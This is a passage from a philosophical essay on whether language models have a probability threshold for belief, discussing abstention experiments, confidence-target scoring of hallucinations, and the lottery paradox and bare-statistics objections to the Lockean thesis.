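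The replies are good, but they support a flexible standard better than a uniformly low one. Mandelkern and Dorst say that standards vary with context and tend to be low when people talk about the future, because everyone knows that little can be certain. Some of their examples are about the past, such as a parent who confidently tells a child how the dinosaurs died out. But someone who asks a model when a bridge opened usually assumes that the answer is on record and that the model has more or less looked it up. Unlike the host, she hasn't invited a guess. If we extend their view to this case, a flat "1932" at a credence of 0.7 may fall short of the standard she reasonably expects, even if the same credence would be plenty for predicting dinner. Because they tie assertion to belief, the standard for belief would have to rise too, so the two would share a standard that varies with context.

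### Points for saying "I don't know"

Developers score language models' answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models state plausible falsehoods partly because tests reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the notation used above, a correct answer earns R = 1, an error costs W = 0 and abstention scores 0, so the threshold is 0 / (1 + 0) = 0. A model with no idea of somebody's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it, so a guess has an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores 0. They prove that under right-or-wrong marking, abstaining is never the best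 response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know", which gives developers who want high scores a reason to prefer the guesser.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. With R = 1 and W = t/(1 − t), the sum R + W is 1/(1 − t), so

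W / (R + W) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

This reverses the derivation of the belief threshold. Easwaran and Dorst start with the value of truth and the penalty for error and work out t, whereas Kalai and colleagues choose t and work out the penalty. The penalties are 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The September 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which must be a slip, because 0.75/0.25 is 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds, and a model with a credence of 0.7 would then gain an average of 0.1 points by answering (0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1), even though it had been instructed to abstain.

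With the correct penalties, the expected scores for answering are:

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Credence of 0.8 | Credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

At a target of 0.75, a model with a credence of 0.8 should answer, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. A model with a credence of 0.7 should say "I don't know", since 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

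Kalai and colleagues don't claim that any target is the right one. They say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Developers would also find it difficult to agree on the right threshold if the instructions didn't state a target. If the question states the target, the marking is fair even if somebody picked the target at random. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it gives the best response at every stated target, and testers can check this by comparing its accuracy and error rates across targets. A test avoids the objection that R and W are unexplained because it can use arbitrary values as long as it announces them, but a theory of belief can't avoid the objection so easily.

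### Can an instruction set a threshold for belief?

A model that follows these instructions perfectly and has a credence of 0.8 that the bridge opened in 1932 will answer "1932" when the target is 0.75 and "I don't know" when it is 0.9. Its evidence about the bridge is the same in both cases. If we treated the target as the threshold for belief, we would have to conclude that the model stopped believing the bridge opened in 1932 because the examiner changed the marking scheme.

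People's answers also differ from their beliefs in the same circumstances. A student may leave a question blank if a mistake would lose her nine marks, even though she still believes that the battle took place in 1415. The game-show contestant named 1760 because a blank was worth nothing, and few people would say that she believed it outright, though defenders of weak belief might. If the model follows the instructions, we can infer from its two responses that its credence is between 0.75 and 0.9. Further targets would narrow the range. Confidence targets could therefore measure credence somewhat as bets do, but for a subject that has no use for money.

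Van Eijck and Renne define a separate belief for each threshold. Someone using their definition could equate willingness to answer at a given target with belief, and this model would then believe the date "with threshold 0.75" but not "with threshold 0.9". This description is accurate, and it gives the same information as the model's credence. It doesn't determine whether the model was sincere, because we would still have to decide which of these beliefs sincerity requires.

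However, a user's instructions can affect whether an answer is misleading. Suppose a model replies "1932" when its credence in that answer is 0.3. If the user wrote "make your best guess", she has no reason to take the reply as a sign of confidence. Without that instruction, the reply would probably mislead her.

If a model had a threshold of its own, and not one set by the examiner, it would tend to abstain below the same level of confidence on every subject, even when the prompt mentioned no penalty for wrong answers. Experimenters can look for such a threshold by comparing a model's confidence with its decisions to answer. It would be a threshold for assertion, and it would also be the threshold for belief only if the model stated exactly what it believed.

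## Do models answer as if they had a threshold?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B have an abstention threshold of their own. They first made the models answer 1,000 factual questions by choosing one of four numbered options. For example, they asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

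A model's confidence was the probability it gave to the number it chose. The models were overconfident, so Kumaran and colleagues divided each model's logits by a constant, fitted on other questions, to bring confidence into line with accuracy. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. They stated no cutoff, but they encouraged abstention by telling the models that some questions might have no correct answer, which was untrue, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

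The models abstained more when their earlier confidence was lower. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices and took its threshold to be the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The threshold was 38.6 per cent for Gemma, 67.5 per cent for Qwen, 74.2 per cent for DeepSeek and about 77 per cent for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure is doubtful, because the coefficients they report for a curve based on confidence alone give a threshold of about 56 per cent. They also tested Llama 70B, but it abstained on only 4 per cent of the questions, and they left it out of the analysis.

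A belief threshold of 38.6 per cent would break Foley's rule that the threshold has to be above one half, but the figure depends heavily on the rescaling. Gemma's rescaling constant was 5.1, so if the three rejected options share the remaining probability equally, a rescaled confidence of 38.6 per cent corresponds to about 89 per cent in the model's original output. The rescaled number is a better guide to how often such answers are right and also predicted abstention better, but the original number is the one the model computed. Whether the model's behaviour puts the threshold above or below one half therefore depends on which number we count as the credence.

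The threshold also varied between questions. At equal confidence, Gemma abstained more on harder questions. Difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right. From the fitted coefficients, the confidence at which Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain runs from about 48 per cent on the hardest questions to 33 per cent on the easiest. Abstention fell gradually as confidence rose, with no sharp change at that point. On the same curve, Gemma abstains about 62 per cent of the time at a confidence of 30 per cent, 35 per cent at 50 per cent confidence and 15 per cent at 70 per cent confidence.

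### Does confidence cause abstention?

A model might abstain because a question looks obscure, without using its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared confidence with other possible predictors of abstention: question difficulty, how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia, and the question's topic and wording. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other factor they tested. Confidence alone still left a lot unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no better than guessing from the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

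They then intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's activations on 500 new questions made it answer more, and subtracting it made it abstain more. Abstention ranged from 7.0 to 66.5 per cent, compared with about 28 per cent without intervention.

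Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1 per cent of this effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options, and 26.2 per cent to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. This breakdown is less informative than it looks, because "confidence in abstaining" is the probability of the token for the fifth option, and Gemma always gave the most probable option as its answer. Moving probability away from the fifth option is therefore almost the same as making abstention less likely. The intervention shows that something in those activations controls whether Gemma answers. It is weaker evidence that this is confidence in the answer, since the vector came from a contrast between answering and abstaining.

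Models may also have more than one kind of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its earlier answer and asked it to rate its confidence in that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the rescaled probabilities did, and the two measures were only moderately correlated (0.32 to 0.43). Yet in all four models, each measure helped to predict abstention even when the other was already known. Gemma's activations just before it answered contained information about whether it would later abstain that the two measures together did not. Describing these models as comparing a single number with a single threshold is therefore too simple, at least when they answer in one token without reasoning first.

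### Following a stated cutoff

In the last part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were more than T per cent confident, and varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. A model that followed this perfectly would be at its even point when T equalled its confidence. The fitted rule for Gemma, leaving out an adjustment for difficulty, is instead roughly

T = 1 + 0.66 × confidence

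Kumaran and colleagues call the 0.66 the scale. Each extra point of confidence offsets a rise of only 0.66 points in the cutoff, so Gemma underweights its confidence relative to the instruction. When its confidence is 80 per cent, it is as likely to abstain as to answer at a cutoff of only about 53.5 per cent.

| Model | Even point with no stated cutoff | Scale | Stated cutoff at the even point when confidence is 80% |
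|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.6% | 0.66 | 53.5% |
| Qwen 80B | 67.5% | 1.49 | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 74.2% | 1.05 | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | about 77% | 1.80 | about 46% |

DeepSeek's scale is closest to the ideal of 1, but its choices were also the least decisive. Under its fitted rule, when DeepSeek is 80 per cent confident, it abstains about a third of the time if the cutoff is 50 per cent and only about two thirds of the time if the cutoff is 100 per cent.

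Gemma's result also depends on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained less than 5 per cent of the time until the cutoff reached 80 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a cutoff of 100 per cent. The figure of 0.66 therefore describes Gemma's behaviour under one favourable prompt.

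### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

These were fairly old models giving one-token answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, some much newer, and asked them to reason before answering. The study used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict.

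For each case they collected 16 outputs. One was a numerical probability, two were ratings on five-point scales, and thirteen were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. They then tried to explain all 16 with one number, z, standing for the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient has the disease. In their model of a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds of choosing "yes" are

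α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the log-odds of z, and β is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The decision is evenly balanced where logit(z) = −α/β, which gives a cutoff for each kind of decision.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether z, inferred from some outputs, predicted the rest. They inferred it from the three probability judgments and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting z consist of two numbers instead of one hardly improved the predictions. In the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other outputs gave together.

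That result is more favorable to reported probabilities than their poor accuracy would suggest. It shows that a capable model's reports and decisions rise and fall together. But Smolin and Wilder fixed the scale of z by requiring it to match the reported probability on average, so the result isn't independent evidence that a report of 0.7 comes from a credence of 0.7.

The credence we measure also depends on the reasoning that comes before it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained roughly half the variation in the probabilities.

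### The same decision in three forms

Smolin and Wilder also checked whether models apply the right cutoff. They posed each decision in three ways that should be equivalent for someone maximising the expected score. In the kidney case, they might tell a model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 5 per cent, tell it that missing a case is 19 times as bad as screening a healthy patient, or offer it a bet that wins 19 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. By the payoff calculation for belief, the bet is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(19 + 1), or 5 per cent. Replacing 19 with 9, 4 and 2 gives cutoffs of 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent.

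Weaker models' cutoffs shifted with the framing. These models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, which could be a kind of risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder plotted the cutoffs of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, stayed closest to the instructed values and showed little effect of framing. For the most capable models, a rule learned from two framings in two domains predicted decisions well in the remaining framing and domain.

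Pal and colleagues argued in 2025 that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions. A model seems to show this mismatch when it gives an event a 60 per cent probability but turns down a bet on it that wins 2 points or loses 1. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weak model may still have a degree of belief behind both responses but convert it into words and bets on different scales. This is plausible when the model's stated probabilities and its willingness to bet at least rise and fall together, but it would make a weak model's stated probability a poor place to apply a threshold.

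### When the payoffs change and the answers don't

A model that follows a cutoff when screening may still lack a sensible policy for answering questions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve such policies by prompting alone. In the prompt, they asked the model for its confidence, stated the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstention, and listed five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." Whenever a model abstained, they then made it guess, to see whether the answer it had withheld was correct.

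On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini with the full prompt answered 56 per cent of the questions and got 36 per cent of those answers wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76 per cent and got 43 per cent of those wrong. Without the request for confidence, it answered only 25 per cent. Asking for a model's confidence evidently changes the policy that the experimenter is trying to measure.

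Zong and colleagues also tried extreme payoffs. If a right answer earns R points, a wrong one loses W and abstaining earns A, then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's credence is above (W + A)/(R + W). The cutoffs in this table come from that formula, and the other figures are their results for GPT-5 mini.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Best cutoff | Errors it held back | Correct answers it gave |
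|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the penalty for an error by 100 should have made the model far more cautious, but its behaviour barely changed. Of its answers, 42.5 per cent were wrong, so it lost about 42 points per answer on average. Overconfidence could explain part of this, because a model that was 99.9 per cent sure of its answers would be justified in giving them. But it can't explain the last row, where abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1. No level of confidence could justify answering there, yet the model still gave 67.7 per cent of the answers it had right. It responded to the large reward for abstaining, but not by calculating the best policy.

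Training hasn't clearly solved this. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on questions with a stated cutoff. In their main scheme, a correct answer earned 1 minus the cutoff, a wrong answer lost points equal to the cutoff, and abstaining scored 0. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge question set, the original model answered 79.4 per cent of the questions when given a cutoff and got 42.9 per cent of those answers wrong. One version trained at several cutoffs answered 27.6 per cent of the questions and got 22.1 per cent of those answers wrong.

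So training made the model more cautious. But when Terven and colleagues raised the stated cutoff from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions this version answered fell by only 2.03 percentage points. It fell by 2.23 points in a version whose training reward ignored the stated cutoff. When a filter instead applied the cutoffs to the original model's calibrated confidence, the same increase reduced the share of answers released from 40.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

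The training method may be partly responsible. It scores each sampled response by how much its reward exceeds the average for other responses to the same question. If every response gives an answer, raising the cutoff by 0.2 lowers every reward by 0.2, and the differences between them stay the same. The model gets a direct signal about the cutoff only when it abstains in some responses and answers in others. The differences between the trained versions were also too uncertain to show that any change to the training helped.

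Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate selector, trained to judge whether an answer was right. Compared with the filter, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2 to 30.9 per cent, averaged over the two cutoffs, and reduced the error rate from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. On another set of questions, NQ-Open, it did better than the filter but still scored worse than always abstaining. The selector's cutoff isn't the answering model's, since the developer could move it from 0.65 to 0.85 without changing the answering model.

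### Acting on a probability and believing it

Every cutoff in Smolin and Wilder's test is below one half. A model that follows the 5 per cent rule will screen a patient whose chance of kidney disease is 8 per cent, but this doesn't show that it believes she has the disease. Like an examiner's confidence target, the cutoff changes with the payoffs even when the model's credence stays the same.

Answering a question is an action too, so an abstention threshold can have the same explanation. Suppose abstaining is worth 0 and Gemma's even point of 38.6 per cent reflects the utilities implicit in its training and prompt. Then an error is about 0.63 times as bad as a correct answer is good. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 74.2 per cent implies that an error is nearly three times as bad as a correct answer is good. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that differences between models reflect implicit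 utilities of this kind. We can describe this with credences and utilities, without mentioning outright belief.

The view that the threshold for belief varies with the stakes was meant to explain why belief might require more than a credence of 0.95 when an error would be serious. Someone who holds this view might reply that the threshold moves together with the cutoff for acting. But it would be strange to extend the view to say that, because screening is cheap, a model believes a patient is ill when it gives illness a probability of 8 per cent.

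To find a threshold for belief, an experimenter would have to look for something that changes at a certain credence, and at the same credence when the payoffs are different. Smolin and Wilder's data can't show whether there is such a threshold, because none of the 16 outputs is a plain answer to whether the patient has the disease. A better test would ask for that answer and also check whether the model uses the claim as a premise. Suppose we show a model a photograph of ordinary traffic on the bridge and ask how likely it is that the photograph was taken before 1932. If the model has a credence of 0.88 that the bridge opened in 1932 and reasons with that credence, its answer should allow for the chance that the bridge opened earlier. At 0.92, it should allow slightly less. But if the model starts to believe the date outright at 0.9 and reasons from it as a settled fact, that allowance should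 drop to almost nothing between 0.88 and 0.92.

One such drop could be a quirk of the question. The evidence for a threshold would be much stronger if, across different subjects, the model also stopped hedging and stopped looking for further evidence at about the same credence, and if changing the reward for a bet on the date didn't shift that credence. Researchers could then push the model's confidence from 0.88 to 0.92 by changing its activations and see whether its reasoning, hedging and searching changed together. The changes needn't look perfectly sharp, since errors in measuring credence would blur them. But if they were all gradual, or each happened at a different credence that depended on the payoffs, the model's credences would explain its behaviour without a threshold for belief.

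## What does the lottery paradox show?

If a language model believes every claim to which it assigns a probability of at least 0.99, it faces the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg raised for human believers in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961). A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which is above the threshold, so the model believes that ticket 1 will lose. It believes the same about every other ticket. If it combines these beliefs, it believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But it is also certain that one will win, so its beliefs contradict each other.

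Three principles about rational belief clash here:

- High probability suffices: it is rational to believe any proposition whose probability is at least t.
- Closure under conjunction: whoever rationally believes A and rationally believes B may rationally believe "A and B".
- No contradictions: it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

The normative version of the Lockean thesis implies that high probability suffices for rational belief, so its defenders have to give up at least one of the other two principles. The descriptive version doesn't conflict with those principles, because it isn't a claim about what is rational.

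### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold blocks the paradox for small lotteries only. Suppose that n propositions can't all be true and that each has a probability of at least t. Each is then false with a probability of at most 1 − t. Since at least one of them must be false, their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. There are n of them, so

n(1 − t) ≥ 1, and therefore t ≤ (n − 1)/n

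If someone is certain that one of n lottery tickets will win, they are also certain that the n propositions "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on are not all true. In a fair lottery, each of these propositions has a probability of (n − 1)/n, which is the highest probability that n propositions can all have when at least one of them is certain to be false.

| Threshold | Smallest fair lottery that produces the paradox |
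|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 tickets |
| 0.9 | 10 tickets |
| 0.99 | 100 tickets |
| 0.999 | 1,000 tickets |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 tickets |

For any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery produces the paradox. A threshold of 1 removes the paradox for lotteries of every size, but a model that never gives any answer a probability of exactly 1 would then believe nothing.

### Giving up closure

Kyburg and Foley both gave up closure. In *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Kyburg (2013) considers a lottery just large enough for the probability that a given ticket will lose to meet his threshold. He would say "no" if asked whether a particular ticket will win. If asked whether it is true that neither of two tickets will win, he would say that he doesn't know, and give the probability. In the 1,000-ticket lottery with a threshold of 0.99, a model could believe that tickets 1 to 10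 will all lose, because the probability of that is 0.99. It would suspend judgment about whether tickets 1 to 11 will all lose, because that probability is 0.989.

In *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013), Kyburg calculates how much probability can be lost when beliefs are combined. If each of k propositions has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not the propositions are independent. Ten premises at 0.99 therefore guarantee their conclusion a probability of at least 0.90. An argument from a single premise loses no probability, because its conclusion is at least as probable as the premise. Makinson, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, similarly calls conjunction a "lossy" rule that can still be of some use in uncertain reasoning.

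Without closure, a believer in the lottery case has an inconsistent set of beliefs but doesn't believe any single contradiction. Kyburg thinks this is tolerable and, in some fields, normal. A scientist can be confident that each of her thousand measurements is accurate to within three standard deviations, and also confident that at least one of them isn't. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, she should be 99.7 per cent confident in each measurement and about 93 per cent confident that at least one of the thousand falls outside that range. She can't follow the usual advice to find and discard the false belief, because she has no way of telling which it is. Littlejohn (2024) also argues that it can be rational to believe a set of propositions that one knows to be inconsistent, at least on one important notion of belief.

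James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens, in *The Preface, the Lottery, and the Logic of Belief* (1999), show how the height of the threshold limits this inconsistency. If the threshold is above (n − 1)/n and the believer's credences obey the laws of probability, no n of her beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. A threshold of 0.99 therefore guarantees that any 99 beliefs are consistent with each other, though 100 may not be. A threshold of 0.6 guarantees consistency only for pairs. So the lottery paradox can't explain why a model asserts p in one sentence and denies it in the next. Either its credences are incoherent or at least one of the assertions doesn't match its beliefs.

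Wheeler (2005) objects in *On the structure of rational acceptance* that Hawthorne and Bovens's framework can represent the acceptance of uncertain propositions but lacks a logic that carries acceptance from premises to conclusions. This matters because we have beliefs largely to use them as premises. The historian who believes that the bridge opened in 1932 combines this with her beliefs about the photograph and the cars in it. If closure fails, three premises she believes at a threshold of 0.99 guarantee the conclusion a probability of only 0.97, which is too low for her to believe it on that basis. She would have to count her premises or go back to calculating probabilities, which having beliefs was supposed to make unnecessary.

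Kyburg regards this as an advantage, because a conclusion that depends on many uncertain premises is riskier than one that depends on a single premise. He is right about the risk, but on his view a belief is a premise that one can rely on alone or with a few others, and "taking the proposition to be true" seems too strong a description of that.

### Adding a condition

Another response is to keep closure and say that high probability suffices for belief only if some further condition holds. The simplest condition is that a new belief must not contradict the beliefs one already has. In the lottery, someone who considers the tickets in order from ticket 1 will believe that tickets 1 to 999 will lose, and will have to conclude that ticket 1,000 will win. If she starts from ticket 1,000 instead, she will conclude that ticket 1 will win. Kyburg objects to this dependence on order. It would be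 especially awkward in a language model, because a user could choose which ticket the model believes will win by choosing the order of the questions.

Choh Man Teng's rule, which Kyburg also discusses, requires each new belief to be probable given the beliefs already accepted. This avoids picking a single winner. Once someone accepts that ticket 1 will lose, 999 possible winners remain, and the probability that ticket 2 will lose is 998/999. With a threshold of 0.99, she can continue until she has ruled out 901 tickets. She must then stop, because the probability that any given one of the remaining 99 will lose is 98/99, just below 0.99. Her beliefs are now consistent and closed under conjunction. But she believes that the winner is among those 99 tickets, and the initial probability of that was 0.099. Which 99 tickets remain still depends on where she started.

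Keith Lehrer proposed that one should accept a probable proposition only if it is more probable than every proposition that conflicts with it. In a fair lottery, this prevents one from believing that any particular ticket will lose. Kyburg's counterexample is a lottery where every ticket has a slightly different chance of winning. One can rule out the ticket with the lowest chance, then the next lowest, and so on, until only the ticket with the highest chance remains. One would then have to believe that this ticket will win, even if its chance is tiny.

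Buchak credits Douven and Williamson with showing in 2006 that if the exception to a threshold rule is purely formal, a modified lottery brings the paradox back. Hannes Leitgeb requires a high probability to be stable. Julia Staffel objects that stability doesn't rule out belief in lottery propositions or belief based on bare statistics. Her objection assumes that such beliefs are irrational, which has some support apart from the paradox.

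### Is a high probability enough?

Even somebody who has never heard of closure may hesitate to say "Your ticket lost" before seeing the result. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, describes a lottery with 20 million tickets, where each ticket's chance of winning is 0.00000005. He thinks a ticket's owner still doesn't know that it is a loser and isn't in a position to assert flatly that it is. She can say "It's probably a loser" or even "It's all but certain that it's a loser".

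A newspaper that gets one result in a hundred wrong reports that the local football team lost. A reader with no other information might have a credence of 0.99 that the team lost, which is lower than the 0.999 she would have that a given ticket lost in a 1,000-ticket lottery. Yet it seems perfectly fine for her to say "The team lost" but not "Your ticket lost." No probability threshold for assertion could permit the first statement and forbid the second.

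In *Knowledge Attributions and Lottery Cases*, Turri tested a related intuition on ordinary people. Participants judged that someone who learned that 99 per cent of lottery tickets lose didn't know that her own ticket would lose. Turri attributes this to a difference between "outside" information, about the rate in a population, and "inside" information, about how a particular item tends to behave. However, his participants were judging knowledge, and a person can believe something without knowing it.

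In *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, Buchak argues that the same contrast affects belief, using two cases based on a well-known problem in law. In the first, a blue bus hits a car at night. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the city's blue buses, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. In the second, a green bus hits the car. Two companies each run half of the green buses, and an eyewitness who is right 75 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company.

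In one case, the rational credence that the Blue Bus Company was responsible is 0.8, and in the other, the rational credence that the Green Bus Company was responsible is 0.75. According to Buchak, however, we should believe only that the Green Bus Company was responsible. If 0.75 is too low for belief, the percentages can be raised to 95 per cent of the blue buses and a witness who is 90 per cent reliable. The stakes are the same in both cases, so a threshold that varies with the stakes doesn't help either. The argument never combines beliefs, so a defender of the Lockean thesis can't escape it by giving up closure.

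On Buchak's view, an increase in credence can even remove a belief. Kelly is on a game show and thinks that a contestant who hates her will choose who wins a prize. Her credence that she won't win is 0.95, and she believes that she won't. Then she learns that a fair 100-ticket lottery will decide instead. Her credence rises to 0.99, but she now believes only that she almost certainly won't win.

### What is wrong with bare statistics?

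Buchak's explanation appeals to causes. Suppose that someone has stolen your phone, that only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91. If you had to bet, you should bet on Jake, but he could fairly complain that you have no evidence about him in particular. A guilty look would be evidence of that kind because his guilt could have caused it, whereas he would be a man whether or not he stole the phone.

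Buchak concludes that no formal feature of a person's credences, taken singly or together, in general distinguishes the ones that rest on bare statistics. A defender of the Lockean thesis might suggest, for example, that a credence based on statistics is easier to dislodge. Buchak tests this by adding a new witness to each bus case who is 75 per cent reliable and names the other company. The credence falls from 0.8 to 0.57 for the blue bus and from 0.75 to 0.5 for the green bus. The new testimony divides the odds by three in both cases, so the statistical credence is no more fragile than the other.

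Jackson (2020) groups lotteries and bare statistics with hedged assertions as cases where evidence may affect credence more than belief. If a friend says "The shop is probably open", one might become fairly confident that it is open without believing it outright.

Not everyone will share Buchak's intuitions. "I think it was the Blue Bus Company" sounds fine, and philosophers who hold that belief is weak would count it as reporting a belief. They could say that the statistics fail to provide knowledge, or that it is unfair to blame Jake because of what other men do. DeRose's working hypothesis is that asserting that a ticket is a loser is problematic because the owner doesn't know that it is. These replies may save the Lockean thesis as an account of belief, but not the idea that a high enough credence makes a flat assertion appropriate, because the difference between the ticket and the newspaper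 report remains.

If high probability isn't enough for rational belief, many ordinary beliefs become harder to justify, because they seem to rest partly on statistics. For example, people believe their parked car is still there partly because thieves take few cars on any one day. Buchak therefore allows that statistics can support belief together with other evidence, as when a fingerprint match is added to a motive, and perhaps sometimes alone. She also admits that it is hard to say what counts as merely statistical evidence. Her cases challenge the claim that credence settles what it is rational to believe, but they don't provide a rule to replace it.

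### Two answers at the same probability

Buchak was writing about people, so applying her contrast to language models is an inference. Suppose a user asks a model for the nationalities of Karin Lindqvist and Maria Porter, two engineers who worked on the bridge. The model's training text contained nothing about Lindqvist, but most people in it with her surname were Swedish, so the model gives "Swedish" a probability of 0.9. The text included several biographies that listed Porter as Canadian. Because the model partly confuses her with another Maria Porter, it also gives "Canadian" a probability of only 0.9.

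With a threshold of 0.9, the Lockean thesis implies that the model believes both answers and that both are sincere. On a view like Buchak's, the model has grounds for believing that Porter was Canadian, but only for believing that Lindqvist was probably Swedish. It should then have said "probably" about Lindqvist, and we can't tell this from its probability of 0.9. Lacking grounds for believing outright that Lindqvist was Swedish doesn't by itself make the answer insincere.

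Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, investigated almost exactly this difference. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have retained her birthplace, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. They developed a method for building sets of examples, specific to each model, that separate exact recall of facts from heuristics like this, guesswork and generic text prediction. They found that processing units called MLP sublayers were important for exact recall in the middle layers of the network, while those in the late layers, at the position of the prompt's last token, were critical for heuristics and guesswork.

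The same word can come from different processes inside a model, but those processes might lead to different probabilities, so this isn't yet evidence against the Lockean thesis. A direct test would pair recalled and inferred answers that have the same probability, such as 0.9, and check whether the model hedges the inferred ones more often or uses them less often as premises. No such test seems to have been published. A consistent difference would be evidence that something besides probability determines what the model treats as true. If there were no difference, a defender of the Lockean thesis could say that the model's beliefs follow its credences, and Buchak could say that some of those beliefs are irrational.

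It may be easier to put the evidence in the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* did this with several kinds of evidence. It found high confidence and accuracy when the evidence was true and relevant to the question, but inconsistent responses when pieces of evidence conflicted. Experimenters could put the two bus cases in a model's prompt, adjust the percentages until its credences were equal, and ask which company's bus hit the car. They would still have to allow for imitation, since the Blue Bus case is common in legal and philosophical writing and a model may have learned the standard answer.

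### Isn't everything a model knows statistical?

One might object that the contrast disappears for language models. They learn mostly by predicting text, so "Canadian" comes from statistics as much as "Swedish" does. If bare statistics can't support belief, the objection goes, a language model has no grounds for believing anything.

This confuses how a model was trained with what supports a particular answer. The newspaper's reliability is also a statistic, and a person's brain may learn to read through a statistical process, but her belief that the team lost still rests on a report about that match. Similarly, biographers wrote that Porter was Canadian because she was, and their sentences changed the model during training. If she had been Mexican, the biographies would probably have said so, and the model would have learned a different answer. But if Lindqvist had been Norwegian, the model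 would still have answered "Swedish", because its answer depends on other people with her surname.

Experimenters can partly check which kind of support an answer has. If they replace Karin Lindqvist with an invented person of the same surname and "Swedish" stays near 0.9, the surname is enough to explain the answer. For a well-documented real person, the record and the surname may both contribute, and it may not be possible to separate them cleanly. A widely repeated claim also doesn't always trace back to the fact. If every biography copied one author's mistake about Porter, the answer "Canadian" would no longer depend on where she came from.

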